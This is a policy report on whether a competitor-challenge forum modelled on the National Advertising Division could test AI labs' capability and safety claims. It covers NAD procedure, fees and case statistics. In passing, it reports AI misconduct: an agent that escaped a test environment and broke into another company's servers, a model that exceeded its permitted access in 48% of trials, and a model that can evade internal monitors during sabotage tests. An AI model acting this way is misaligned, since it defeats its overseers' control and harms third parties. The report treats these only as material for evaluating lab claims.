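# Competitor challenges as a check on AI labs' safety and capability claims

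## What is a competitor challenge, and which claims by AI labs could it test?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish claims about how well their models write software, how often the models overstep their instructions and how much danger they pose. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, because the lab usually holds the test questions, the records and the exact version of the model tested. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors".

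Rival labs are better placed than most outsiders to check a lab's claims. They employ people who build the same kind of model and run the same kind of test, and they stand to lose customers when a competitor exaggerates. They already compare their results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its leading model, lists the model's scores beside those of models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model, which takes over from the main one. Both companies have an interest in the technical question of whether this omission helps or hurts Fable,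 but they have no neutral body to ask.

In a competitor challenge, one company files a formal complaint that a rival's public claim is false, misleading or unsupported, and a neutral body decides. The US advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to hear such complaints about advertising, and NAD has since published thousands of decisions. Companies take part voluntarily, but NAD refers those that refuse to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Because NAD counts claims on a company's own website as advertising, a competitor could in principle challenge a lab's launch page there today.

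AI labs have no equivalent forum where they routinely contest each other's safety tests and risk assessments. Such a forum, called a "challenge body" in this report, is so far only an idea, although news outlets reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### Evaluations, system cards and safety frameworks

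An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, resisted malicious instructions planted in outside content that the model reads while working for a user. The rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

Those figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. This one covers, among other things, the model's training data, its use inside OpenAI before release and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). OpenAI logged six changes to the card between September 9 and September 29. One corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test on health questions, because OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier runs. Since a card can change after publication,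 a company that wants to contest one has to say which day's version it means.

A safety framework is a lab's published commitments on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Under a framework such as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a lab names the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, sets up ways to detect when a model reaches them, and prepares countermeasures. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework. This means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

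### Five kinds of claim

Labs make five kinds of claims in these documents and on the accompanying launch pages. How fully a rival could check a claim depends a good deal on which kind it is.

A comparative capability claim ranks a model against others. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". That phrase is too vague to test, but the scores in the table beneath it are specific enough. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Anthropic lists 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A rival could rerun the test if it had the tasks, and it could also question how the test was run. Anthropic gives Fable's score at extra-high effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into a task, and Gemini's at medium effort. There may be a good reason for the difference, and Google would be entitled to ask for it.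 On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic concedes in a footnote that each lab's scores come from different tasks, so comparing its 76.3% with OpenAI's 61% means little.

A claim that a model is the best is harder to test when it doesn't name a benchmark. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" meaning, roughly, that the model does what its makers and users intend). There is no agreed measure of intelligence. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra beats the older Claude Fable 5.1 at scientific research (68.1% to 52.6%) but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of reasoning across disciplines (57.2% to 65.6%).

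Comparisons also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and the product page gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, the scientific research test. On November 17, OpenAI announced a new high score on the same test, nine points above GPT-6 Astra's. If OpenAI was using the 68.1% that Anthropic lists for GPT-6 Astra, the new score is about 77%, and Anthropic's lead on that test lasted eight days.

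An absolute capability score gives one model's result on one test, without comparing it to a rival's. For example, OpenAI wrote that "Astra saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score." The test is made up of very hard mathematics problems, and someone with the problems, the model and the same settings could check the score by rerunning it. Such a score can be wrong even if the lab didn't intend to mislead anyone. The HealthBench error stood from September 3, when OpenAI published the card, until September 22, and a rival that reran the test might have caught it sooner.

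Safety test results look just as exact. OpenAI built a new evaluation after an incident in July 2026, when one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to access. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without its usual safeguards. "GPT-6 Astra did this in 0% of cases," OpenAI reported. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. A rival with an ordinary customer account could not repeat it, even if it could get hold of the tasks, because it cannot remove a model's safeguards.

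Some labs publish safety results that compare their models with a named competitor's. *GPT-6 Astra*, a separate OpenAI page for business customers, reports results from an internal test of hazards such as deleting data or exposing confidential information. In that test, Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has a strong incentive to dispute that figure but can't reproduce it as long as the test stays internal.

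A challenger can also dispute either the number in a safety result or the conclusion drawn from it. OpenAI could have measured 0% correctly and still be wrong to conclude that Astra is its most aligned model. Six days after the launch, the company expanded the caveats in the system card, warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Labs also claim to have kept their commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, and OpenAI reported in the system card that "Workloads that were not compliant with these safeguards were paused". This claim is factual, but the evidence is in OpenAI's own logs and its staff's memories, so a rival could hardly contest it without a leak.

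Anyone can check some other commitments using public information. For example, Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not yet published a model card, a document much like a system card.

Labs also change their commitments. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published reviewers' findings that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, so it has a known point of view, and its seven reviewers worked largely from public material.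 But the finding points to a real gap, because a lab can rewrite its framework and then truthfully say that it complies with the new version.

Predictions and opinions about risk are the hardest claims to check. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic assesses that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", a judgment that no experiment could yield. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, calls such threshold judgments "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He agrees with Anthropic that its newest model falls short of the next danger threshold for biological weapons, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, a challenger cannot prove the claim false.

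A rival could still challenge the facts on which opinions rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic also says that its internal measurements do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that is attributable to AI. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. This estimate does not refute Anthropic's claim, because it came out about six weeks after the card and may not measure quite the same thing, but a neutral body could hear arguments about evidence of this kind.

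### Challenges, audits, licences and whistleblowers

A rival starts a challenge after a lab publishes a claim, and the challenge concerns only that claim. An audit is broader, with an independent examiner inspecting a company's books or systems whether or not anyone has complained. The Federation of American Scientists points to the accredited firms that audit public companies and wants a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors and assign them to labs. Outside testers such as METR already do some of this work, but without such a system.

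A licence is permission a company needs before it can sell a product. Aircraft makers must pass independent certification, and a drug company cannot certify its own drug as safe and effective. A challenge body would have no such power to block a model's release.

A whistleblower report comes from an insider who has seen what the company does, so it is the most likely source of evidence on whether OpenAI paused those workloads, which rivals know almost nothing about. Governments can also contest safety claims. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, calling its promises about safety and security deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

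A challenge tests a lab's claim, not its product, so a lab that accurately describes its model's flaws cannot lose a challenge to that description. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. If that description is accurate, no rival could successfully challenge it, however worrying the behaviour. A lab that says nothing is also protected, because it has made no claim to test.

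### What "working" would mean

Four tests are more useful measures of a challenge body's success than the number of cases it decides, because a body could decide many cases a year and still do little for safety.

Competitor challenges would be a useful check only if rivals disputed the important claims, not mainly benchmark scores. A lab has an obvious commercial reason to dispute a rival's coding score, and it can often gather the evidence itself. Claims about catastrophic risk and about whether a lab has kept its commitments bear more directly on public safety, but they are the hardest for a competitor to check, and challenging them may win it few customers.

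The body's decisions would have to be accurate, because upholding a false claim or striking down a true one would mislead the public in a neutral party's name. To judge most safety results accurately, the body would need access to tests and model versions that labs now keep private.

Labs that lose a challenge would have to correct their claims soon enough for the correction to matter. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, eleven weeks later. A correction that arrives after the next model has launched does little for anyone who chose the old one because of the claim.

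A voluntary body cannot stop a lab that expects to lose from declining to take part or ignoring the decision. Outside pressure would have to make refusal worse for the lab than compliance. That pressure could come from a regulator with the power to investigate, or from customers who treat a refusal as an admission.

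## How does an NAD case run, from complaint to decision?

The US advertising industry created NAD to keep the government from regulating it. Consumer groups had spent the 1960s attacking advertising, and in 1970 Elting, then chairman of the American Advertising Federation, warned a Chicago advertising club of "ticking sounds" in the congressional hearings and pressure groups. Elting argued that the industry should respond by deciding its own fate. Eight months later, on May 13, 1971, the federation, two other trade associations and the Council of Better Business Bureaus announced a new council to set policy for NAD and an appeal body, the National Advertising Review Board (NARB), according to the encyclopedia article *Electronic retailing self regulation program*. *Dispute Resolution*, a chapter in a legal handbook, still lists minimising "unnecessary government involvement" among the system's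 main purposes.

BBB National Programs, a nonprofit, now runs both NAD and NARB. Phyllis Hurwitz Marcus, who heads NAD, and Mary Engle, who leads the parent organisation's policy work, both used to work at the FTC, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). NAD's staff decide cases, and outside panels at NARB hear appeals.

Challengers have helped fund the system through filing fees since 2001, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD/NARB Filing Fees to Increase, Effective Feb. 1, 2016*. The advertiser, the company whose claim is in dispute, usually pays nothing unless it appeals. This gives NAD a financial reason to keep challengers happy. But NAD depends on advertisers to take part voluntarily, and they would probably stop if they thought the challenger always won.

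### What a company can challenge

The current rulebook, BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), took effect on July 1, 2025. It defines national advertising as a paid commercial message, in any medium, that reaches a substantial part of the United States and whose content the advertiser controls. The message must aim to bring about a sale or persuade people "of the value or usefulness of a company, product or service".

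NAD reads this definition broadly. It has reviewed company websites, and in a case Verizon brought against T-Mobile, a rival phone company, it reviewed a press release, an online savings calculator, two commercials and a brochure (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue Certain Comparative Savings Claims*, 2025).

An AI lab's launch announcement would easily fit the definition. A system card is a harder case, because the lab could argue that it publishes the card to inform researchers and regulators, not to sell anything. A challenger could reply that the launch page repeats the card's best numbers. A risk report or a safety framework is even less like an ordinary advertisement, and NAD does not hear complaints about political or issue advertising.

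NAD also will not open a case, and will close one it has opened, if the claim is the subject of pending litigation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore prevent NAD from reviewing some of the company's safety promises. Nor will NAD take a case if the advertiser permanently withdrew the claim before the complaint arrived and promises in writing not to use it again. A lab that replaces its flagship model every few months can often make that promise without losing anything.

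NAD can also refuse a complaint "of such technical character that NAD could not conduct a meaningful analysis", but it does handle some technical evidence. According to a digest of telecom cases from BBB National Programs (2025), NAD recommended in 2021 that the cable company Charter drop a claim of "fastest overall speeds" for its mobile service, because Charter's own speed-test data showed the fastest speed was never available nationwide.

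NAD has also judged AI claims. In a case that Mondaq describes, the children's products company Dorel defended a claim about software that interprets a baby's cries. NAD examined the training data, the model's performance on new data, and whether the product on sale used the same model. Dorel's evidence showed about 92% accuracy, in line with existing research. NAD might reasonably decide that it can't evaluate a test of whether a model will sabotage its developers' work, because such a test lacks the small set of right answers that a cry classifier has.

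### Filing, fees and the three tracks

Any person or organisation may file a challenge, except a law firm acting for a client it won't name. NAD tells the advertiser who the challenger is, so a lab could not challenge a rival anonymously.

The challenger uploads a letter that identifies every claim it wants NAD to consider, including implied claims, which are messages a reader would take from an advertisement that doesn't state them. It should also attach any evidence it has. If the complaint covers too many claims or more than one product, NAD can ask the challenger to narrow it, split it or accept a longer schedule.

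NAD cases follow one of three tracks. Standard is the default. Fast-Track SWIFT (Single Well-defined Issue Fast Track) is for cases with one clear issue that doesn't require complex evidence. Complex is for cases with several expert reports, difficult scientific or technical evidence, or many claims about different products.

| | Standard | Fast-Track SWIFT | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit for each brief, without exhibits | 20 | 5, with at most 5 exhibits | 30 |
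| Filing fee, challenger's revenue under $250 million | $10,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Filing fee, revenue from $250 million to $5 billion | $37,000 | $42,000 | $53,000 |
| Filing fee, revenue of $5 billion or more | $48,000 | $53,000 | $79,000 |
| Advertiser's first answer due | 15 business days | 10 business days | 15 business days, unless NAD sets another schedule |
| Decision due | 20 business days after the last brief or meeting | 20 business days after NAD sends the complaint to the advertiser | 30 business days after the last brief or meeting |
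| Cases closed in 2025 | 87 | 26 | 6 |

Corporate members of BBB National Programs, called National Partners, pay 20% less than the fees in the table. In 2025, NAD also closed 24 compliance proceedings, which are follow-up cases on whether an advertiser carried out an earlier recommendation.

Fees have risen for large companies and fallen for small ones. In 2014 a non-member paid $15,000 if its annual revenue was under $1 billion and $25,000 if it was higher, according to Ad Law Access' *NAD Filing Fees to Increase in January* (2013). The January 2025 increase again did not apply to companies with revenue under $250 million, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Updates Filing Fees for 2025*. Even the highest fee is trivial for a leading AI lab. A small developer or a nonprofit might find $10,000 an obstacle, although NAD can waive or reduce the fee in cases of hardship.

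SWIFT is fast because each side makes only one submission. The appliance maker Dyson used it to challenge its competitor SharkNinja over an air purifier whose screen reads "Clean Air 100%". According to Mon, in *NAD Determines 100% Claims Aren't 100% Clear*, Dyson argued that buyers would take this to mean the machine had removed every impurity from the air. The advertiser has four business days to object that a case is too complicated for SWIFT. NAD can move the case to a slower track at any point if the challenger agrees.

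A variant of SWIFT considers only whether a disclosure is prominent and complete enough, and it costs $14,000 regardless of the company's revenue. It would suit some disputes over AI benchmarks well. For example, Google could ask whether readers of Anthropic's comparison table would notice the different effort settings, and NAD could answer without rerunning any benchmarks.

Most challenges to safety results would belong on the Complex track, where the parties and NAD agree on a schedule at the start. NAD meets with each side after the advertiser's first response, so both learn early about NAD's concerns with the evidence. But NAD closed only six Complex track cases in 2025, a third more than the year before. A challenge body for AI labs would have to routinely handle a kind of case that NAD rarely sees.

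### Briefs, meetings and the decision

On the Standard track, the advertiser answers with its substantiation, the evidence it must already have when it makes a claim. The challenger then has ten business days to reply, and the advertiser has ten more for a final response. NAD can ask either side for more data.

NAD usually meets with each side separately, and witnesses and experts attend, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). Neither side may bring new evidence to a meeting unless NAD has asked for it. This rule matters because the other side isn't there to respond.

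An advertiser that thinks the challenger's own advertising is false cannot contest it in the same case. It has to file a separate complaint and pay the fee. Venable advises companies to consider, before they file, whether they make similar claims themselves. The leading AI labs all publish benchmark tables and safety scores, so any lab that filed a complaint would have to expect one in return.

The two companies can also settle and have the case closed. NAD may then open its own case on the same claims, which it calls a monitoring case. A forum for AI labs would need this power even more, since two labs might find it convenient to stop questioning each other's safety claims.

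NAD has 20 business days after the last meeting to reach its decision. It can find that the evidence supports a claim, or recommend that the advertiser modify or discontinue the claim. The advertiser then has five business days to submit a statement that it will comply or appeal. It can include up to half a page of comment but may not reargue the case. If the advertiser refuses to comply, NAD refers the case.

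If both sides use all the time the rules allow, a Standard case takes 70 business days, or 14 weeks, to reach a decision. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra sooner than that, after 11 weeks. A challenger can save several weeks by waiving its reply, but then the advertiser's evidence goes unanswered. A SWIFT case takes four weeks, or up to six if NAD needs more information.

### Appeals and publication

The advertiser has an automatic right to appeal to NARB. The challenger must first persuade NARB's chair that a panel would probably reach a different result, and in a SWIFT case the challenger has no right to appeal. A Standard appeal costs $33,750 and a Complex one $38,500, with 20% off for members.

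The chair normally appoints five panelists: three from companies that advertise, one from an advertising agency and one member of the public. Nobody whose employer competes directly with the advertiser may sit on the panel. BBB National Programs (2021) announced a pool of 98 panelists for 2024, so the chair can usually find people from other industries. So few companies build the most capable AI models that a challenge body could not fill a panel with experts from uninvolved labs.

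The panel considers new arguments but no new evidence, and it does not have to defer to NAD's reasoning. Even so, panels upheld NAD in all eight appeals they heard in 2025. That is some evidence that NAD decides consistently, but eight is a small sample and companies choose which cases to appeal.

An appeal adds months to a case. NAD announced its decision in Verizon's case over T-Mobile's savings claims on May 19, 2025. BBB National Programs announced the outcome of the appeal 12 weeks later, on August 11, in *National Advertising Review Board Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue Certain Express Savings Claims* (2025). A full Standard case followed by an appeal of that length takes half a year.

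BBB National Programs publishes a press release and a summary of each decision. The National Advertising Division (NAD) charges for access to the full text, although journalists can get it on request. After a case closes, NAD will not accept another complaint about substantially the same claim, except in extraordinary circumstances.

### AT&T against T-Mobile

A recent dispute over satellite phone coverage went through most of these stages. T-Mobile advertised its T Satellite service with the line "If customers can see the sky, they're connected", and its competitor AT&T challenged that claim and several others about prices and benefits. On January 8, 2026, NAD found some of the price claims supported but recommended that T-Mobile modify or discontinue other claims, including those about satellite coverage, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile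 Claims Supported, Recommends Modifications to Others* (2026). T-Mobile appealed.

In March a NARB panel agreed with NAD. Nobody disputed that T-Mobile lacked support for a claim of universal coverage, so the only question was whether the advertisements made one. The panel concluded that they did. It reasoned that consumers know little about satellite technology, so advertisers have to be careful not to overstate what it can do. It recommended that T-Mobile drop the line about the sky and another that promised "you will never miss a moment", according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue or Modify Certain T Satellite Claims*.

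Although the subject was technical, the question was about language, which a panel drawn mainly from the advertising world is well qualified to judge. The same panel could probably decide what a business customer takes "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" to mean. It would be far less qualified to judge whether OpenAI's test for overstepping permissions measures what OpenAI says it does.

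The case also seems to have taken much longer than 14 weeks. BBB National Programs' annual report lists it as number 7458, with a decision in the December 2025 issue of NAD's case reports. Number 7461, between the same two companies, was already closed in the May issue. If NAD numbers cases in the order it opens them, AT&T's challenge took at least seven months, not counting the appeal. One case doesn't establish an average, but a lab could release two or three models in that time.

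T-Mobile could have refused to take part, as it did in another AT&T challenge, which concerned the capacity of T-Mobile's 5G network. NAD announced a referral to the Federal Trade Commission in that case in December 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

### The advertiser has to prove its claim

At NAD the advertiser has to prove that its claim is true, whereas in a lawsuit the company that sues normally has to prove that the claim is false. Venable points out that this makes NAD a favourable forum for challengers.

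This is probably the most valuable feature of the system for AI labs. Anthropic, for example, could contest OpenAI's internal comparison of Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 without rerunning it. Anthropic would file a complaint giving its reasons for doubt, and OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence or lose.

Courts can order a company to hand over documents, including ones that hurt its case, but NAD can only request them. Because the burden of proof is on the advertiser, withholding evidence risks a finding that it has not supported its claim. That risk is usually enough to make the advertiser submit something.

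NAD's process does not ensure that an advertiser submits all its evidence. A lab that had run a safety test five times could submit only the best run. NAD requires studies complete enough for an expert to evaluate, and it can reject data that a party initially withheld without good reason. But it has to suspect that something is missing, and it cannot search the lab's records.

NAD cannot award damages either, so a successful challenger gets only a recommendation that its rival change the claim. NAD's decision is not a finding that the advertiser broke the law, and an advertiser admits nothing by taking part. These low stakes make companies more willing to submit to the process, but an advertiser keeps whatever it earned from a false claim while the case was running.

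### Evidence the challenger cannot see

An advertiser may show NAD trade secrets and other proprietary data without showing them to the challenger. It has to mark the confidential parts, explain in writing why they need protection and confirm that they are not public. It also has to give the challenger a redacted copy and a comprehensive summary, with as much as possible about the methods and results. If the summary is missing, the challenger has strong grounds for an appeal. (Anyone who copies these rules should correct a slip in them. Two passages have the advertiser sharing "only the unredacted version" with the challenger, which would defeat the purpose.)

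Only the advertiser can submit evidence confidentially. NAD returns any material that a challenger wants to keep from the advertiser. During an appeal, the challenger must leave the meeting while the panel discusses the advertiser's confidential evidence.

Treating the two sides differently makes sense because a company could otherwise file a complaint just to see a competitor's research. But the challenger often knows best where a test might have gone wrong, and a summary written by its opponent is a poor basis for finding out. Some advertisers have also abused the rule. The Rose Sheet's *NAD Fed Up With ‘Confidentiality’ Cop-Outs; Are Advertisers ‘Hiding The Ball’?* reported that NAD had grown tired of companies claiming confidentiality without adequate reasons.

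AI labs would claim confidentiality constantly, often with justification. Test questions lose their value once another lab can train on them, and the details of a biological weapons evaluation could be dangerous. Yet the main argument for competitor challenges is that rival labs have the expertise to spot a bad test. If they see only summaries, the challenge body has to supply that expertise itself. NAD may consult outside experts after notifying the parties. In most safety cases, a challenge body for AI claims would need independent specialists with full access to the evidence.

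### Why the winner cannot advertise its victory

Companies in an NAD case agree not to issue a press release about the decision or use it in advertising or promotion. They need written permission from the head of NAD to send the decision to anyone outside the case. They must keep the case confidential while it is pending, and NAD can drop the case if one of the parties publicises it.

BBB National Programs says the ban on publicity exists because NAD needs a "confidential, professional, unbiased atmosphere". More practically, if winners could advertise their victories, companies would file complaints to generate material for their next campaign. Advertisers would see each complaint as the start of a publicity attack, and many would refuse to take part, since nobody can force them to. A winner could also present the decision as an endorsement of its product, which NAD never gives. AT&T has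 gone to court over the rule.

The temptation would be at least as strong for AI labs, which already put their rivals' scores on their launch pages. A finding that a competitor had exaggerated its safety record would be very useful to a lab trying to win over a bank or a government department.

But secrecy does more harm when the claim is about safety. A lab and its rival could know of serious doubts about a safeguard for 14 weeks or more while the people relying on it were unaware of them. A challenge body could keep the ban on promotion and still announce each case itself when it opens, naming the disputed claim and saying that it has not yet reached a view.

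## Who files challenges, and which claims does nobody challenge?

Competitors file most of the complaints NAD hears. Of the 143 cases it closed in 2025, 106 started with a competitor and 34 with NAD's own monitoring, according to BBB National Programs. Public interest groups filed three and consumers filed none.

The 143 cases include 24 compliance proceedings, so there were fewer separate disputes than cases. Competitors filed 83 of the other 119 cases, or 70%, and NAD opened 33.

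Consumers can file challenges, according to a BBB National Programs digest of environmental cases, but none of the cases that NAD closed in 2024 or 2025 came from a consumer. This is probably because of the fee and the work of writing a brief. Someone who overpaid for toothpaste has little reason to spend thousands of dollars to get the label changed.

The "public interest" category is also smaller than it looks, because two of its three challengers were trade groups, judging from the case list. The International Bottled Water Association challenged a company that sells water in cartons. The Cookware Sustainability Alliance, a coalition of cookware manufacturers, challenged Caraway, a maker of ceramic pans, for suggesting that ordinary nonstick cookware is toxic. NAD recommended that Caraway modify or drop those comparisons, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division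 Finds Certain Claims Supported* (2025). Only the third challenger, the animal advocacy group Animal Partisan, had no commercial interest. It challenged Certified Angus Beef and lost.

### How challengers fare

Challengers rarely lose outright. The table excludes compliance proceedings, and its 2024 figures come from BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025).

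| Outcome | Competitor cases, 2025 | Competitor cases, 2024 | Monitoring cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims supported | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claims modified or discontinued | 41 | 46 | 17 |
| Mixed | 19 | 22 | 7 |
| Closed administratively | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Referred to government | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 83 | 81 | 33 |

Over the two years, advertisers successfully defended every challenged claim in only 7 of 164 competitor cases. In 2025, 60 of the 83 cases ended with the advertiser changing or dropping at least some of its claims, or with NAD recommending that it do so.

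However, "modified or discontinued" includes claims that NAD never judged. Ezra AI, which sells whole-body MRI scans, withdrew claims that its competitor Prenuvo had challenged. NAD recorded the case as "Modified / Discontinued" without ruling on any of them, according to BBB National Programs' *Case #7445* (2025). *The Ad Standard* (2025), from the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes three more such cases, all about weight-loss drugs. So the table measures how often challengers get a claim changed or withdrawn, which is more often than they prove it unsupported.

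NAD can close a case administratively for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a settlement or a lawsuit. Six of the 12 competitor cases it closed this way in 2025 involved one supplement company, JB7.

The success rate is also a poor guide to advertising in general, because companies choose which claims to contest. A challenger pays a fee and uses its lawyers' time, so it will usually pick a claim that looks weak. The advertiser then has to prove the claim. Some disputes never reach NAD. Lawyers at an industry conference discussed how companies should prepare for "the inevitable demand letter", a private complaint that often comes before a formal one, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC and NAD Enforcement Priorities & ANA 2025* (2025).

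NAD's staff choose their targets too, and they did not fully support the advertiser in any of the 33 monitoring cases. The same results from a challenge body for AI labs would not show that nearly all the labs' claims are false.

### A few rivalries dominate

Three groups of disputes account for 38 of the 83 competitor cases. Telecom companies fought 17, and 15 of those involved AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon. AT&T filed five against T-Mobile.

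Procter & Gamble, which makes Crest toothpaste, took part in 12 cases, eight as challenger and four as advertiser. GuruNanda, which sells mouth oils and whitening products, brought those four. Procter & Gamble had challenged GuruNanda first, and in December 2024 NAD recommended that GuruNanda stop claiming "natural teeth whitening" for its oils, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Teeth Whitening Claims for Oil Pulling Products be* (2024).

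NAD fully supported Procter & Gamble in three of GuruNanda's four challenges to Crest. In the fourth, it supported the toothpaste's name and performance claims but recommended changing the phrase "extra strength fluoride", according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Claims for Crest’s Deep Stain Remover Toothpaste Supported* (2025). GuruNanda did better against Oral Essentials, a smaller target, and both of those challenges led to changes.

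Crest won because Procter & Gamble had done the research. Simpson Thacher reports that the company gave NAD clinical studies and laboratory tests of the active ingredient for its Gum Detoxify toothpaste. The other two complete victories for advertisers in 2025 came in disputes between T-Mobile and Verizon. A well-prepared advertiser can evidently win at NAD, though few advertisers do.

The drug makers Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk filed another nine cases against pharmacies and clinics that sell compounded (pharmacy-mixed) versions of their weight-loss drugs. Eight ended with claims modified or discontinued, and NAD referred the ninth to the government.

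NAD attracted 27 new challengers in 2025, up from 17 the year before. A challenge body for AI labs could not count on new challengers, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If two of them decided not to challenge each other's claims, a large part of the checking would stop.

### Why rivals might leave important claims alone

There is a simple argument that competitors won't challenge the AI claims that matter most. A company files a challenge when a rival's claim costs it sales. Its own claims must also survive the same scrutiny, because the rival can file a complaint in return. If so, nobody will challenge a flaw the whole industry shares, or a claim that misleads the public without taking customers from anyone.

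NAD's cases fit the idea that companies file to protect their sales. Mobile carriers challenge each other's prices, savings and coverage, and the drug makers were competing with the compounding pharmacies for patients. Companies also challenge health, safety and environmental claims when those claims can win customers. BBB National Programs classes 31 of the 83 competitor cases as involving health or safety claims and four as involving environmental claims, where much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

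A rival would have good reason to contest an AI safety claim that wins business. Anthropic, for example, could lose contracts over OpenAI's claim that Astra produces far fewer unintended outcomes than Claude Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's assessment that Opus 5.5 carries a low risk of catastrophic harm probably attracts few customers, so OpenAI and Google would have little commercial reason to pay lawyers to challenge it, even though anyone could be harmed if it is wrong.

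It is harder to test whether rivals ignore shared flaws, because NAD has no list of the cases that nobody filed. Its own monitoring gives some idea of what competitors leave alone. In 2025, 12 of the 33 monitoring cases were about influencers, who often promoted a product without clearly disclosing their connection to the brand. Many brands rely on influencers, and competitors raised endorsements in only four of their 83 cases, which is about what one would expect if rivals ignore flaws they share.

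A company with a different kind of product can still challenge a claim that other competitors leave alone. Oral Essentials sells whitening products without hydrogen peroxide. It challenged GuruNanda for calling its peroxide products "enamel safe", and NAD recommended that GuruNanda stop, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends GuruNanda Discontinue "Enamel Safe" Claims for Whitening Products* (2025). A challenger that also used peroxide would have invited the same question about its own products.

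There may be no AI lab in Oral Essentials' position. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four labs for retreating from promises to pause development, and none of the four could comfortably accuse another of doing so. A lab that had kept such a promise could make the accusation, and would have its own record to advertise, but a challenge body can't assume that for every shared flaw there is a lab without it.

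### Fear of retaliation

Companies do file NAD challenges against companies that have challenged them. In the cases closed in 2025, five pairs of companies challenged each other. ZenBusiness and Tailor Brands, which both help people set up companies, each won changes to the other's claims. GuruNanda filed four complaints about Crest after Crest's owner, Procter & Gamble, filed one about GuruNanda. The timing looks like retaliation, although GuruNanda may simply have doubted Crest's claims.

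Another pair of companies may have agreed to drop their complaints against each other. Reckitt challenged the probiotics that JB7 sells under the name Physician's Choice, and JB7 challenged Reckitt's probiotic, Digestive Advantage. NAD closed both cases administratively, and they appear in consecutive monthly issues of its case reports. If so, each company got what it wanted, but buyers never learned whether either company's claims were true.

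The threat of retaliation doesn't deter every company. Two challenges by T-Mobile against Verizon and two by Verizon against T-Mobile were decided in 2025. Both companies have large legal departments, and losing usually means rewriting one advertisement.

AI labs might have more to fear, since each publishes many figures that a rival could contest in return. Some labs also do business together. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so a successful challenge to Anthropic could hurt Google's investment. The cookware makers reduced the risk of retaliation by filing as a group, so that no single company was the obvious target, but this helps little in an industry with only a few companies.

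### AI cases mostly start with NAD

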